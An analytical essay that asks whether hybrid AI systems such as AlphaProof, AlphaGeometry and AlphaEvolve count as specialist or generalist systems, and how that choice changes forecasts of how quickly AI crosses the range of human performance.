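# Language models combined with search or specialized training: generalist or specialist systems?

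## Hybrid systems and the time AI takes to cross the human range

In July 2024 two AI systems from Google DeepMind, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, solved four of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the leading mathematics competition for school students, which put them at silver-medal level. According to Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024), people first translated the problems by hand into formal mathematical language. For AlphaProof this was Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. The systems then solved one problem within minutes and took up to three days on others, while contestants get two sessions of four and a half hours.

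Hybrid systems join a language model to a search procedure, an automatic checker or training for one domain. AlphaProof is one example, and its result could be compared with those of either specialist or generalist systems. It combines a pre-trained language model with AlphaZero, the learning algorithm that had earlier mastered chess, shogi and Go, and it only proves or disproves statements in Lean, so it can be seen as the next in a line of game-playing programs. But a language model suggests its proof steps, and much of its practice material came from Gemini, DeepMind's general-purpose model, which the company had tuned to translate ordinary mathematical prose into Lean. In these respects it looks more like a general model with specialized additions.

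In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022), the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano put a 4% probability on an AI solving the hardest problem at any of the International Mathematical Olympiads from 2022 to 2025. His bet was with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that AI could pass through human levels of ability very fast. AlphaProof solved the hardest problem of 2024, which only five contestants managed. How much that should change anyone's view of general AI depends partly on what kind of system did it, and the companies seem to agree. When the OpenAI researcher Alexander Wei announced a gold-medal result a year later, he stressed that it came "not via narrow, task-specific methodology" (quoted in Willison, 2025, *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*).

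### Three working concepts

The human range on a task is the span of performance from a weak human to the best one. In chess, Elo ratings, which are calculated from game results, run from about 800 for a beginner to 2882, the highest any person has reached. The bottom of the range is partly a choice. AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* points out that on most tasks some people can do nothing at all, so a literal range would start at zero. In practice, people start it at "beginner" or "amateur", and these labels can cover very different levels of skill.

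Crossing time is the time AI takes to go from the bottom of a human range to the top. It is measured in calendar time across the whole field, and the program that reaches the top is usually not the one that began the crossing.

A reference class is the set of past cases someone uses to forecast a new one. Any new case belongs to many reference classes, and two careful people can pick different ones. Philosophers call the difficulty of choosing among them the reference class problem.

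These concepts matter most for forecasts of what happens once AI can do AI research. For example, the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) has a stage that begins when AI can do all of a leading project's coding and ends when AI matches the best human researcher in "research taste", meaning skill at choosing directions and experiments and learning from them. The length of that stage depends partly on how quickly AI's research taste improves. There is no set of past cases of machines acquiring research taste, so an outside check on the estimated speed has to use cases from other skills.

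### The case histories

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the likely course of AI, has compiled the cases that people borrow most often.

| Domain | Start | End | Crossing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 1957: the Bernstein program, at about 800 Elo | 2006: Rybka 1.2, rated 2902 | about 49 years |
| Go | before 1987: programs stronger than human beginners | 2017: AlphaGo beats the top-ranked player, Ke Jie | over 30 years |
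| English draughts | about 1956: Arthur Samuel's program plays on television | 1994: Chinook draws six games with the champion, Marion Tinsley | about 38 years, at least 33 |
| StarCraft | 1998: bots able to beat a new player | 2018: AlphaStar beats a strong professional | about 21 years |
| Diabetic retinopathy (an eye disease) | 1996: first algorithm, just below specialists | 2016: Google's algorithm level with eight specialists | "around ten years", though the dates give twenty |

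The rows do not all measure the same thing. Chess has the clearest measure, player ratings, and AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) applies it strictly. The crossing ends when Rybka's rating passed that of the best human, not when Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, because winning one match does not prove a higher rating. Ending at Deep Blue's win would shorten the crossing by nine years. The start date is less certain because it relies on a graph by the roboticist Hans Moravec that gives no source for its early points.

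*Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) has to rely on informed guesses about the early programs, which seldom played in human tournaments and so had no ratings. The date when AI passed the top of the human range is more certain, because within months of the match against Ke Jie, a newer AlphaGo won 89 of 100 games against the version that had played him.

This data has no rating scale for draughts. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* (2020) relies on direct play against people. Chinook never beat Tinsley, who withdrew because of illness after the six draws, so the record shows at most that Chinook was about as good as the best player. The level shown for StarCraft is lower still. Korzekwa (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft*, labels the row "beginner to superhuman", but AlphaStar's opponent seems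 to have placed thirteenth in that year's professional circuit, and the 1998 start date comes from private conversations with people who write StarCraft bots.

The medical case is hardly comparable to the others in the table. Johnson's *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in diabetic retinopathy* measures sensitivity (the share of diseased eyes a grader catches) and specificity (the share of healthy eyes a grader clears). Specialists averaged 82% sensitivity and 95% specificity. The 1996 algorithm already had 88.4% and 83.5%, so the row covers only the last part of the human range, which still took two decades by the page's own dates.

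None of these defects is large enough to turn decades into months. The table does lack variety, since four of its five cases are competitive games. AI Impacts (2020) also found a much faster case outside games. Image classification on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, took only three years to go from the level of an untrained person to that of a trained one. The image classifiers were specialist systems too, meaning that they were built or trained for one domain and were of little use outside it. So specialist systems tend to cross the human range slowly, with at least one clear exception.

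### From narrow cases to general AI

People compiled these histories to settle an argument about how quickly AI would cross the human range. Yudkowsky and others had reasoned that human brains are nearly identical in design, so the engineering distance from a dull person to Einstein should be small and AI should cover it quickly. Katja Grace of AI Impacts responded with the historical record, arguing in *The slow traversal of 'human-level'* (2015) that if narrow AI generally crosses the human range slowly, general AI will probably take some time too. She reasoned that a bundle of gradually improving skills would not produce a sudden jump in the total, and she saw no obvious reason why a more general method should progress faster. Scott Alexander, reviewing the data on Slate Star Codex in 2017, found it "overall very convincing" and looked for ways to reconcile it with Yudkowsky's reasoning.

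Grace also listed ways the inference could fail. Perhaps hardware drove progress in chess and Go, while better algorithms or more training data would drive progress in general AI. Or perhaps human methods of thinking gain more from scale than chess programs do. A chess program gains 30 to 60 Elo points each time its hardware doubles. From the loose correlation between brain size and intelligence, Grace estimated that doubling the size of a human brain might add something like 300 points. Grace acknowledged that this figure is very rough, but if it is anywhere near right, the chess record is a poor guide to systems that scale the way brains do.

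A reader's comment under the post made what now looks like the stronger objection. A chess champion differs from a beginner in both general intelligence and years of chess training, so the human range in chess mixes the two. Suppose, the commenter wrote, that someone trains a neural network to predict text, then trains it further on British history and sees a large gain. The two scores might be twenty years of AI progress apart, but that gap would reflect the effect of specific training and would be little guide to how long general ability takes to improve. The commenter wanted to hold the specific training fixed, at zero if necessary, and vary only the quality of the general training.

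That experiment was hypothetical when Grace wrote, but foundation models have since made something close to it routine. The Center for Research on Foundation Models at Stanford University coined the term in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) for models that are trained on broad data and can be adapted to a wide range of tasks. GPT-3 was among its examples, and familiar current ones include Gemini, GPT and Claude. Each generation of chess program got better because someone worked on chess. A foundation model learns law, chemistry and programming in one training run, so its progress on any single skill draws on the money and data spent on all of them. AI Impacts had already acknowledged that past crossing rates would be a weaker guide to the future if progress came about in a substantially different way, as it does with foundation models.

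Recent progress does look faster. Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, conclude that where AI has recently passed expert baselines, it has tended to go from well below expert level to expert level or better in one to two years. Their clearest example is GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. In late 2023, experts with doctorates scored 65% on it and the best model scored 39%; roughly a year later, the best models had passed the experts. But those one to two years cover only the upper part of the human range, so they are not directly comparable with the 49 years AI took to cross the whole range in chess. The eye-disease case is a fairer comparison, and the gap there is still about tenfold.

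Surveys of AI progress tend to mix generalist and specialist systems. Margondai and colleagues treat the 2024 result of AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 and the 2025 gold of Gemini Deep Think, a general model, as two steps in one advance, without asking whether they are the same sort of system. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) charts AI against human performance from 1998 to 2024, and the lines get steeper in later years. It notes that some of the earlier results came from models that were not general-purpose, so part of the steepening may reflect a change in the kind of system charted.

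### The parts of a hybrid

A hybrid can have up to four parts, and arguments about classification usually turn out to be about which of them did the work.

One part of the system is the base model, a language model that generates a proof step, a geometric construction or a piece of code. Another is the verifier, a program that checks or scores a candidate answer without human judgement. Lean is a verifier for proofs. For a problem in combinatorics, the verifier may be a few lines of code that count the points in a set and check that the set breaks no rule. Because the verifier rejects every wrong answer, the system can succeed even if the base model is wrong most of the time.

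The search procedure selects what to try next, such as which unfinished proof to extend or which of many mediocre programs to show the model again so that it can try to write a better one. Some hybrids also train the base model on a single kind of problem, which changes its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour.

Four systems come up again and again in this debate.

- AlphaProof searches over possible proof steps in Lean, and every proof that Lean accepts goes back into training its language model, over millions of problems before the contest and on variations of the contest problems during it.
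- AlphaGeometry, which Trinh, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations*, introduced, alternates between a rule-based engine that deduces everything it can from a diagram and a language model, trained from scratch on 100 million machine-made proofs, that adds a new point whenever the engine gets stuck.
- FunSearch, the work of Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023), in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, shows an off-the-shelf code-writing model some of the best programs found so far, asks for a better one, scores the result and repeats, about a million times, without ever retraining the model.
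- AlphaEvolve likewise keeps a population of programs that language models rewrite and evaluators score, as *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes, and it too does without training on the target problem, a point that *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (2026) gives as the contrast with methods that adapt a model's weights to each problem.

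AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry therefore have all four parts, while FunSearch and AlphaEvolve lack the domain training. Anyone who wants to put all hybrids in the same reference class has to address that difference first.

### What the choice does to a forecast

An invented example shows what is at stake. Suppose that specialist systems have crossed three human ranges, in 20, 30 and 40 years, and that generalist systems (systems that perform many unrelated tasks without anyone rebuilding or retraining them for each) have crossed two, in 2 and 4 years. A hybrid then crosses a range in 6 years. A forecaster who uses the median of each class gets these numbers:

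| The hybrid counts as | Median for specialists | Median for generalists |
|---|---|---|
| a specialist | 25 years | 3 years |
| a generalist | 30 years | 4 years |

Moving the hybrid into the generalist class makes both forecasts longer. It was the fastest of the specialists, so removing it raises their median time, and it is the slowest of the generalists, so adding it raises theirs. Counting the hybrid's success as general AI's in order to show faster progress therefore produces a slightly slower forecast.

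The classification has a larger effect on forecasts for the next hybrid. Suppose a new hybrid has just reached beginner level at some task, and a forecaster wants to know when it or its successors will match the best people. The forecast is 25 years if hybrids count as specialists and 4 years if they count as generalists, even though the new system and the old milestone are the same in both cases.

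Real forecasts are sensitive in the same way, though not necessarily in the direction that the chess and Go histories suggest. Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* estimates how much AI ability improves, in standard deviations of human ability within a profession, with each tenfold increase in effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms). Comparing GPT-3.5 with GPT-4 on human exams, and OpenAI's successive o-series reasoning models on programming and mathematics contests, gives about 1 standard deviation. AlphaGo Zero, a version of AlphaGo that learned Go purely by playing itself, gives 2 to 4. The essay's median guess is that there would be six tenfold increases in the first year after AI fully automates AI research. It uses 1.2 standard deviations for each, which gives a total of about 7. At the AlphaGo Zero rate, the total would be 12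 to 24.

So Go is the fast case here, although it took over 30 years in the AI Impacts table. Grace counted calendar years for the whole field, whereas the Redwood figure comes from one training run. Between hours 15 and 40 of that run, the program went from the level of roughly the thousandth-best human player to better than the best. Redwood Research warns that comparisons within a single run can make progress look misleadingly fast, and thinks AI actually crossed the human range in Go more slowly than that rate would predict. It also suspects that the AlphaGo Zero figure would drop to about 1, level with the language models, if the program had to play without search.

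## The case for counting hybrids as specialists

DeepMind's account of AlphaProof invites comparison with Go programs. *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025), the technical paper on the system, still called it "AlphaZero-inspired" a year after AlphaProof's Olympiad result.

Descent from AlphaZero is a weak reason to call AlphaProof narrow, though. The algorithm itself learned three different board games. The narrow things were the programs that came out of it, since the one that had learned chess could not play Go. So a good argument for the specialist label has to concern the finished system. It needs four premises:

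1. Each hybrid works only where a verifier exists.
2. People choose the problem, the formal language and the scoring function.
3. Developers trained some hybrids on millions of examples from a single domain.
4. No hybrid, as built, could do an unrelated task.

If all four are true, a hybrid's score mostly reflects the work people put into that one task, as a chess program's rating does. A fast crossing then shows what a well-funded team can do on a task such as Olympiad mathematics, but it is very weak evidence about how fast AI is improving at law or running a research project.

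By Google DeepMind's figures, the first AlphaGeometry, published in January 2024, could solve 53% of the Olympiad geometry problems of the past 25 years, about the rate of an average bronze medallist. By that July, AlphaGeometry 2 could solve 83%, slightly above the average gold medallist. If AlphaGeometry is a specialist like the chess programs, forecasters of general AI should more or less ignore this progress. But anyone who classifies it this way also has to accept that specialists can improve from bronze-medal to gold-medal level in months.

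### Epoch AI's version

Few people have argued for this classification outright. The essay that comes closest is *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities*, which Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, published shortly before the July 2025 Olympiad. Its author thought it best to analyse AlphaProof and similar systems separately from the leading language models, because AlphaProof "only solves math problems" and writes only in Lean. The author also considered AlphaGeometry 2 too specialized, and its domain too constrained, to reveal much about general AI.

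Much of the essay's case comes from how AlphaProof solved Problem 6, the hardest of 2024. The task is to prove that a function with a certain property must also have another. People solve it by building up abstract facts about the function, such as that it never takes the same value twice. AlphaProof instead applied the given property over and over until it had a long, tedious proof by cases. The organizers' guide for graders lists seven solutions, and none looks like AlphaProof's. AlphaProof failed to solve the two combinatorics problems, which it seems can't be solved this way.

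Problem 6 ranks near the top in difficulty for humans, but it may have been much easier for a machine unaffected by tedium. This matters when measuring AI against the range of human ability. In a note, Epoch AI wonders whether AlphaGo's famous "move 37" also relied more on brute force than people realize. However, the mathematician Timothy Gowers, who helped score the 2024 solutions for Google DeepMind, called one non-obvious construction "very impressive, and well beyond what I thought was state of the art".

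Christiano wrote in 2022 that an AI winning the Olympiad challenge might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%. (Transformative AI is, roughly, AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did.) Someone who counts hybrids as specialists would reject most of that increase if the winner were a hybrid. Epoch AI gave AlphaProof a 70% chance of gold in 2025, almost all of it from scenarios in which the system ground through enough problems, and thought such a win would teach people little.

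That verdict rests partly on the systems' past results rather than their classification. AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 had missed gold by one point the year before, so a gold medal would have been no great surprise, and the same would be true of a general model with that record. Epoch AI also gave AlphaProof a 5% chance of producing a creative solution, which it said would break new ground. Someone who held the specialist view strictly would have to discount such a solution too.

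In 2024, the gap between hybrids and general models was a reason to credit a hybrid's results to its specialized machinery rather than its language model. The Algorithmic Bridge, a newsletter on AI, noted that the leading chatbots of the time ranked 9.9 below 9.11, and concluded of AlphaProof that "the non-LLM part is the one that solves the math". The best general models could still solve only two of the six problems on the 2025 US olympiad, by Epoch AI's count. The gap lasted about a year. In July 2025, OpenAI's general model solved five of the six problems at the international olympiad, as Willison recorded. AlphaProof could still be a specialist after that, just as a chess program remains one however well a chatbot plays chess.

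### Training, translation and scope

The premise about training is strongest for AlphaProof. Hubert and colleagues report that, on the hardest problems, it practices on millions of variations of the problem at hand. It is hard to think of anything more specialized than a network adapted to a single problem, since even a chess program uses the same weights in every game.

AlphaGeometry 2 looks even narrower than AlphaProof, most clearly in the problems it cannot express. In their early 2025 essay *AlphaGeometry2*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis pointed out that the system accepts only problems in its own symbolic language. Six of the 50 Olympiad geometry problems since 2000 fall outside that language, some because they need three-dimensional geometry. So do many easy problems that never come up at the Olympiad but that a good high-school student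 could solve. Davis and Marcus called the system "nowhere close to being a single general-purpose learning architecture", and gave ChatGPT and AlphaZero, the ancestor of AlphaProof, as examples of more general systems.

Their essay argues directly about how general the system is, and it supports the fourth premise more strongly than the argument requires. AlphaGeometry 2 could not do much of ordinary geometry, let alone unrelated tasks.

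The human contribution is harder to assess. In *AlphaProof, AlphaGeometry, ChatGPT, and why the future of AI is neurosymbolic* (July 2024), Marcus called the hand translation of the contest problems a "kind of cheat", arguing that a system with human coders in the loop is not really autonomous. That seems a fair complaint about the medal, because contestants have to understand the questions themselves. Hand translation can also raise the score substantially. DeepMind later tried automatic translation on the 50 geometry problems, and it worked for 30. Davis and Marcus concluded that a system starting from the English text would solve at most 60% of them, compared with 84% with human translators.

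But needing help with translation reflects a limit on autonomy more than on generality, and AI gradually takes over this kind of help, as Gemini already had for AlphaProof's practice problems. Needing people to choose the problem is an even weaker reason to call a system a specialist, because people also choose the problems for ChatGPT and for human contestants. The need for a scoring function is a stronger reason. Before FunSearch or AlphaEvolve can work on a problem, somebody must decide what counts as a better answer and write a program that measures it, and in some fields that would be most of the work.

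The specialist case is weakest for FunSearch and AlphaEvolve, because they lack domain training and so the third premise does not apply to them. Epoch AI observed that AlphaEvolve's research results had all come from numerical optimization, where a program can check a proposed answer, and considered this a different sort of achievement from proving theorems. The argument for calling these two systems specialists therefore depends almost entirely on the verifier and the people who write it.

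### What "neurosymbolic" does and does not mean

Marcus's 2024 essay is one of the best-known arguments that AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry are something other than language models, and it could easily be cited for the specialist side. He called both "hybrid neurosymbolic systems". Neurosymbolic AI combines neural networks, which are good at quick guesses from familiar examples, with symbolic systems, which follow explicit rules, as logic and ordinary computer programs do. DeepMind had already used the word for AlphaGeometry. Marcus argues that language models cannot check their own work, so they belong inside larger systems that can, much as a child uses the times table as one part of long multiplication.

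This is a claim about architecture, and Marcus's conclusion was almost the opposite of the view that hybrids are specialists. He was delighted with the two systems because he thought they pointed towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with the breadth of human ability. "There can be no path to AGI without neurosymbolic AI", he wrote. He did not think they were close to AGI, and he listed other requirements, such as ways to build models of the world from text and video.

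He has kept this view, and the label has come to cover more systems. In *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*, Belle and Marcus (2026) describe a "broad church" that includes chatbots with a code interpreter attached, although a footnote leaves open whether a Python interpreter counts in the same way as a dedicated logic solver. They consider the approach probably necessary for general AI but certainly not sufficient. In April 2026, in *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM*, Marcus added Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to a list that already included AlphaProof, AlphaGeometry and AlphaEvolve. His evidence was leaked source code in which hand-written if-then rules with 486 branch points surround the language model.

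A category that includes both AlphaGeometry and Claude Code cannot separate specialists from generalists, and Marcus does not use it that way. A day later, in *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI*, he praised a hybrid from Tufts University that stacks blocks in the Tower of Hanoi puzzle. It succeeded 95% of the time on the three-block version, compared with 34% for the best purely neural competitor, and 78% of the time on a four-block version it had not seen. But he complained that it was "purpose-built" and said he wanted a general-purpose system that could work out what each occasion required.

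Critics of neurosymbolic AI are more useful to the specialist side. The computer scientist Richard Sutton's "bitter lesson" is that general methods that use more computing power eventually beat methods built on human knowledge. In Scientific American he applied it to current AI, saying that "adding a symbolic, more manually crafted element is probably a mistake". If Sutton is right, that would help explain why progress in hybrids might not carry over to new domains, since someone has to craft the symbolic elements again for each one. However, he was discussing how to build AI, not which past cases a forecaster should use.

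### Does needing a verifier make a system narrow?

General models learn from verifiers too. Epoch AI itself notes that the reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward) that makes language models good at mathematics relies heavily on problems with short answers, which are easy to check. If dependence on a verifier were enough to make a system a specialist, GPT, Gemini and Claude would also be specialists, and the class would include nearly every system and be useless to a forecaster.

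The natural reply is that these hybrids still need a checker after training, while a chatbot does not. Without Lean, the trained AlphaProof cannot distinguish a finished proof from a failed one, and without a score, FunSearch cannot select which programs to keep. A chatbot trained partly on millions of automatically graded answers can still draft a letter that no program can grade. OpenAI's 2025 model had no tools at the Olympiad and wrote its proofs in ordinary language. *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal* quotes Wei, who announced the result, as saying that progress on such proofs meant "going beyond the RL paradigm of clear-cut, verifiable rewards". So at least one general model had begun to do without a strict verifier even in training.

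This reply is sound, but needing a verifier at run time only limits a hybrid and doesn't make it a specialist. Such a system can still do a great deal, because verifiable tasks include formal proofs, packing problems and any program with a good set of tests. With a new scoring program, AlphaEvolve can start on an unrelated problem without retraining, which a chess program cannot do. AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry do count as specialists, because they also have domain training and a formal language, both of which AlphaEvolve lacks.

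Another reply is to accept the objection and say that general models' successes in mathematics are narrow too. Marcus has moved toward this view. After an OpenAI reasoning model disproved an 80-year-old conjecture of the mathematician Paul Erdős in May 2026, Marcus quoted the computer scientist Cal Newport in *Checking the math behind OpenAI and Anthropic's latest headlines*. Newport granted that the model had worked without the intricate scaffolding of earlier mathematical systems, but he warned against generalizing from mathematics and coding to other work.

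The comparison with chess became explicit in November, after the mathematician Levent Alpöge used Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude*, compared the proof to Deep Blue's win over Kasparov, "an absolutely amazing use of brute force in a special-purpose way". He pointed to Alpöge's months of guidance and to the project's reliance on Lean and mathlib, a library of over two million lines of formal mathematics that took many people years to write. Biology and business have nothing comparable, and formal checking is hard in those fields.

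Those are real differences between mathematics and other fields. But the Deep Blue analogy fails as a comparison of systems, because Deep Blue could only play chess and Claude can do many other things. The special-purpose parts were Lean and its library. Marcus's argument works as one about tasks, that fast progress where a computer can check the answer is poor evidence about progress where it can't. Epoch AI had made a similar point in 2025, when it said that even a general model's medal would be "helpful for mathematicians, but not clearly more".

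Anyone who argues this way doesn't need to classify hybrids, because they would discount AlphaProof and Claude equally for working in the same field. The discount would also affect some parts of a forecast of automated AI research more than others. Much of coding comes with tests, so fast crossings in mathematics might be a fair guide to it, but research taste has no verifier and would need other evidence. Even that depends on whether practice on checkable problems also makes a general model better at uncheckable ones, which the chess programs couldn't have shown because each had only one skill. Experiments are needed to measure the size of that effect.

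## The case for counting hybrids as general models with tools

The argument for the generalist view starts with how easily people can move AlphaEvolve to an unrelated problem. On this view, a hybrid is a general model with good tools, and its milestones are mainly early signs of what the base model can do.

The argument is that the base model supplies the ideas and the verifier only rejects the bad ones. The scaffold is thin, and people reuse it across unrelated domains. Results improve when a better base model is used in the same scaffold, and a year or two later a general model reaches the same level without the special parts. If all of this is true, the ability came from the model, and the scaffold made the result arrive sooner.

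Hardly anyone has explicitly argued that hybrids belong in the reference class of general models with tools. Most of the support comes from engineers who wanted to know which parts of their own systems they still needed. In *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues (2026) reported that a simple loop around Gemini proved all nine of the open problems that their elaborate system, AlphaProof Nexus, had proved. They described an "ongoing shift from specialized trained systems toward simple agentic loops". Their finding is relevant to how hybrids should be classified, although they were comparing designs and did not address that question.

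### Ideas, scaffolds and better models

Google DeepMind (2025) announced AlphaEvolve as a pairing of Gemini's "creative problem-solving capabilities" with automated evaluators, which is roughly the first premise in promotional language. The technical paper, *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025), more soberly describes the models' main job as digesting earlier solutions and proposing ways to improve them. Older evolutionary programs changed code at random, whereas a language model makes edits that a programmer might make.

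But many of those edits are routine. In *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) recorded 121 runs of four systems with the same basic design as AlphaEvolve and had a language model label every edit. The most common kind of edit tuned numbers already in the program, which an ordinary optimizer can also do. About 30% of the lines the systems added were exact copies of lines they had deleted earlier. Edits that changed a program's structure or made it run faster were rarer but more likely to raise the score.

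Pelleriti and colleagues also ask whether these systems find new ideas or recombine ones already in the model. This hardly matters for the generalist argument, because an old idea that came from the model still shows what the model can do. Tuning matters more, since a score that rose because the system tried many numerical values is a poor measure of the base model's ability.

AlphaEvolve fits the second premise well on reuse. Novikov and colleagues applied one scaffold to over 50 mathematical problems, scheduling in Google's data centres, chip circuits and the code that trains Gemini. On matrix multiplication, AlphaEvolve beat an earlier AI system designed for that problem. Google DeepMind (2026) has since added uses in physics and electricity grids. The scaffold is harder to call "thin", since it includes a database of programs, a procedure for assembling prompts and staged tests. But a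 system with a thick scaffold can still be general if the scaffold works in every domain. Domain training is the real obstacle to calling a system general, because AlphaProof's millions of practice problems cannot be reused for chip design.

The third premise is easiest to test in software engineering, where many models have been run in the same scaffold. Coding agents are less specialized than AlphaProof, but they show how much a better model can make up for a simpler scaffold. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) collects scores on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems from real software projects. In mini-SWE-agent, a minimal scaffold, Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 52.8% of the problems and GPT-5.5 solved 82.6%. The developers' own scaffolds beat the minimal one by 10.9 points with Claude 3.7 Sonnet but by only 2 with Gemini 3 Pro. The gap was still about 7 points in OpenAI's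 GPT-5 family, so it hasn't narrowed uniformly.

*Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026) describes the reverse experiment, in which the model stayed fixed while the scaffold changed across 35 successive releases of one coding agent, Qwen Code. According to Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé (2026), in *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need*, the later releases brought no statistically significant improvement. The test used 50 tasks with two runs of each, so it could have missed a modest gain. *SWEeper-Bench* (2026), a test of how well agents find bugs in interactive software, likewise attributes most of the variation between agents to the model.

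In *Beyond the Model*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that scaffolds do not always help less as models improve. In public SWE-bench results, the best and worst scaffolds around one model were 19.4 points apart, nearly as much as the 22.8 points between Claude models in one scaffold. They then ran ten models in a simple and an elaborate scaffold. For repairing reported bugs, the elaborate scaffold helped stronger models less. For open-ended jobs, such as writing a whole program, it could help stronger models more, apparently because only they could use its extra components. A better model still improves the results, as the third premise requires.

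The fourth premise, replacement, has the best-known examples. The general model's Olympiad gold came a year after the hybrids' silver. In programming contests, OpenAI's general reasoning model o3 did better without hand-written contest strategies than an earlier model did with them.

### Sutton's essay and its use against scaffolds

Many of these engineers get their theory from Richard Sutton, the critic of "manually crafted" elements quoted earlier. In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) describes a pattern that recurs across 70 years of AI research. Researchers build their own knowledge of a subject into their programs, which helps at first and is satisfying. Then progress levels off, and a cruder method that can use far more computing power overtakes them. Because computing power keeps getting cheaper, methods that can use more of it have the advantage over any period longer than about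 one research project.

Chess programs built on human understanding of the game lost to programs that relied on massive search, and much the same happened in Go 20 years later. In speech recognition, statistical models beat programs that contained knowledge of words and the human vocal tract. Sutton admits that building in human knowledge and relying on computation "need not run counter to each other", but thinks they usually do in practice, because working on one takes time away from the other.

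In 2026 several teams applied this argument to scaffolds. A rule such as "plan the proof, then split it into lemmas" is human knowledge about proving theorems, so it should help for a while and then stop being worth the trouble. Moalla, Rammal and colleagues (2026) argue this about formal mathematics in *h1*, where their simple loop mostly matched or beat specialized workflows that used the same model. They expect newer models to absorb the strategies that people now write into scaffolds. They concede that the loop's connection to Lean is hand-designed, and that the quality of that connection strongly affects the results.

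Brilliantov and colleagues tested the idea on machine-learning contests. They compared a single session of a coding agent with a few tools against four published systems that organized the model's search, giving each the same model, hardware and 24 hours. With the open model GLM 5.2, the single session won medals in 62.5% of the contests, compared with 47.1% for the best of the other systems. Letting the model run code and read files directly helped more than anything else they tried. With a weaker model, one elaborate system had a higher average than the single session, but the difference was within the margin of error. These results fit Sutton's pattern, in which built-in knowledge helps until the general method gets strong enough.

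Farahbakhsh, Sela and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDiscover*, apply the lesson differently to programs like FunSearch and AlphaEvolve, keeping the search but letting the model run it. In the older systems, a fixed rule picks which past attempts the model sees, so a stronger model can only write better candidates. If the model also decides what to look at and when to change course, a stronger one should improve the search as well. Their system matched or beat every rival using the same model on eleven standard tasks. However, they never compared different models on the same task, so the claim about stronger models remains untested.

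Sutton's essay supports the generalist view less than its popularity with these authors might suggest. Sutton recommends search and learning, and he credits search with beating Kasparov. AlphaProof uses both methods, so it is a rather good example of what he recommends. The essay also does not clearly favor language models, which learn from human writing. Sutton ends by asking for agents that "can discover like we can, not which contain what we have discovered".

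Sutton also uses "general" to describe methods rather than finished systems, and a general method can produce a narrow program, as AlphaZero did with chess. His essay therefore gives a reason to expect the hand-written parts of hybrids to lose their value, but it doesn't establish whether a hybrid is a generalist or a specialist.

### Where the milestones would go

If the generalist view is right, a hybrid's crossing belongs in the series for general AI, but its date is slightly too early. For Olympiad mathematics, the date is too early by at most about a year.

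A one-year gap between hybrids and plain language models can distort the measured time to cross a human range if the crossing is short, though it would matter little over the decades that AI took in chess. Suppose plain models reach the bottom of a range in 2022, a hybrid reaches the top in 2024, and a plain model does so in 2025. A forecaster who uses the earliest date for each end gets a crossing time of two years, although plain models took three. If a hybrid had also reached the bottom a year before plain models, the two errors would cancel out. It is safest to use the same kind of system at both ends.

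On this view, hybrids also help predict what later general models will be able to do. If a general model needs an elaborate search around it to do a task today, its successors should soon do it in a simple loop.

### Results that would count against it

That last expectation could be wrong. If specialist parts kept an advantage over a simple loop with the same base model and budget, they would be adding an ability that the model lacks.

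In *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents*, Rodionov (2026) built an agent that uses the same code and prompts for every task and tested it on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games whose rules the player must work out. An agent with controls written for those games did better, even when both used GPT-5.6-sol, a strong recent model. The special controls contained no extra rules or solutions. One small change, a script that restarted the game after each loss, closed between a third and three-fifths of the gap. The general agent already had instructions for restarting but did not use them reliably.

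Rodionov did not match the two agents' costs, so this is not a refutation, but it does show that even a tiny missing part can matter. In mathematics, Tsoukalas and colleagues say their full system keeps an advantage on the hardest problems "for now".

The claim that specialist parts give no lasting advantage needs a time limit, because without one a defender can always wait for the next model. Moalla and colleagues come close to this when they give their loop a newer model to overtake a specialized system that still uses the old one. They admit that the specialized system would probably improve with the newer model too. A fair test would give both sides each new model and the same budget. If the specialist parts still came out ahead after two or three generations, the generalist view would be hard to defend.

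Cost matters in these comparisons because systems given equal time can spend different amounts. Brilliantov and colleagues gave each system equal time in their contests, but the plain session's model use cost $12.12 a run, about six times the $1.95 for one elaborate rival. Renting the hardware cost more than either model bill.

It would also count against the view if a better base model brought no gain, and this seems to have happened with FunSearch. Novikov and colleagues list FunSearch as getting "no benefit from larger" language models, while their own system, AlphaEvolve, improves with stronger ones. A stronger model may have had little room to help FunSearch because it drew millions of samples to evolve functions of only 10 to 20 lines. Whatever the reason, FunSearch's results are doubtful evidence of how good its base model was.

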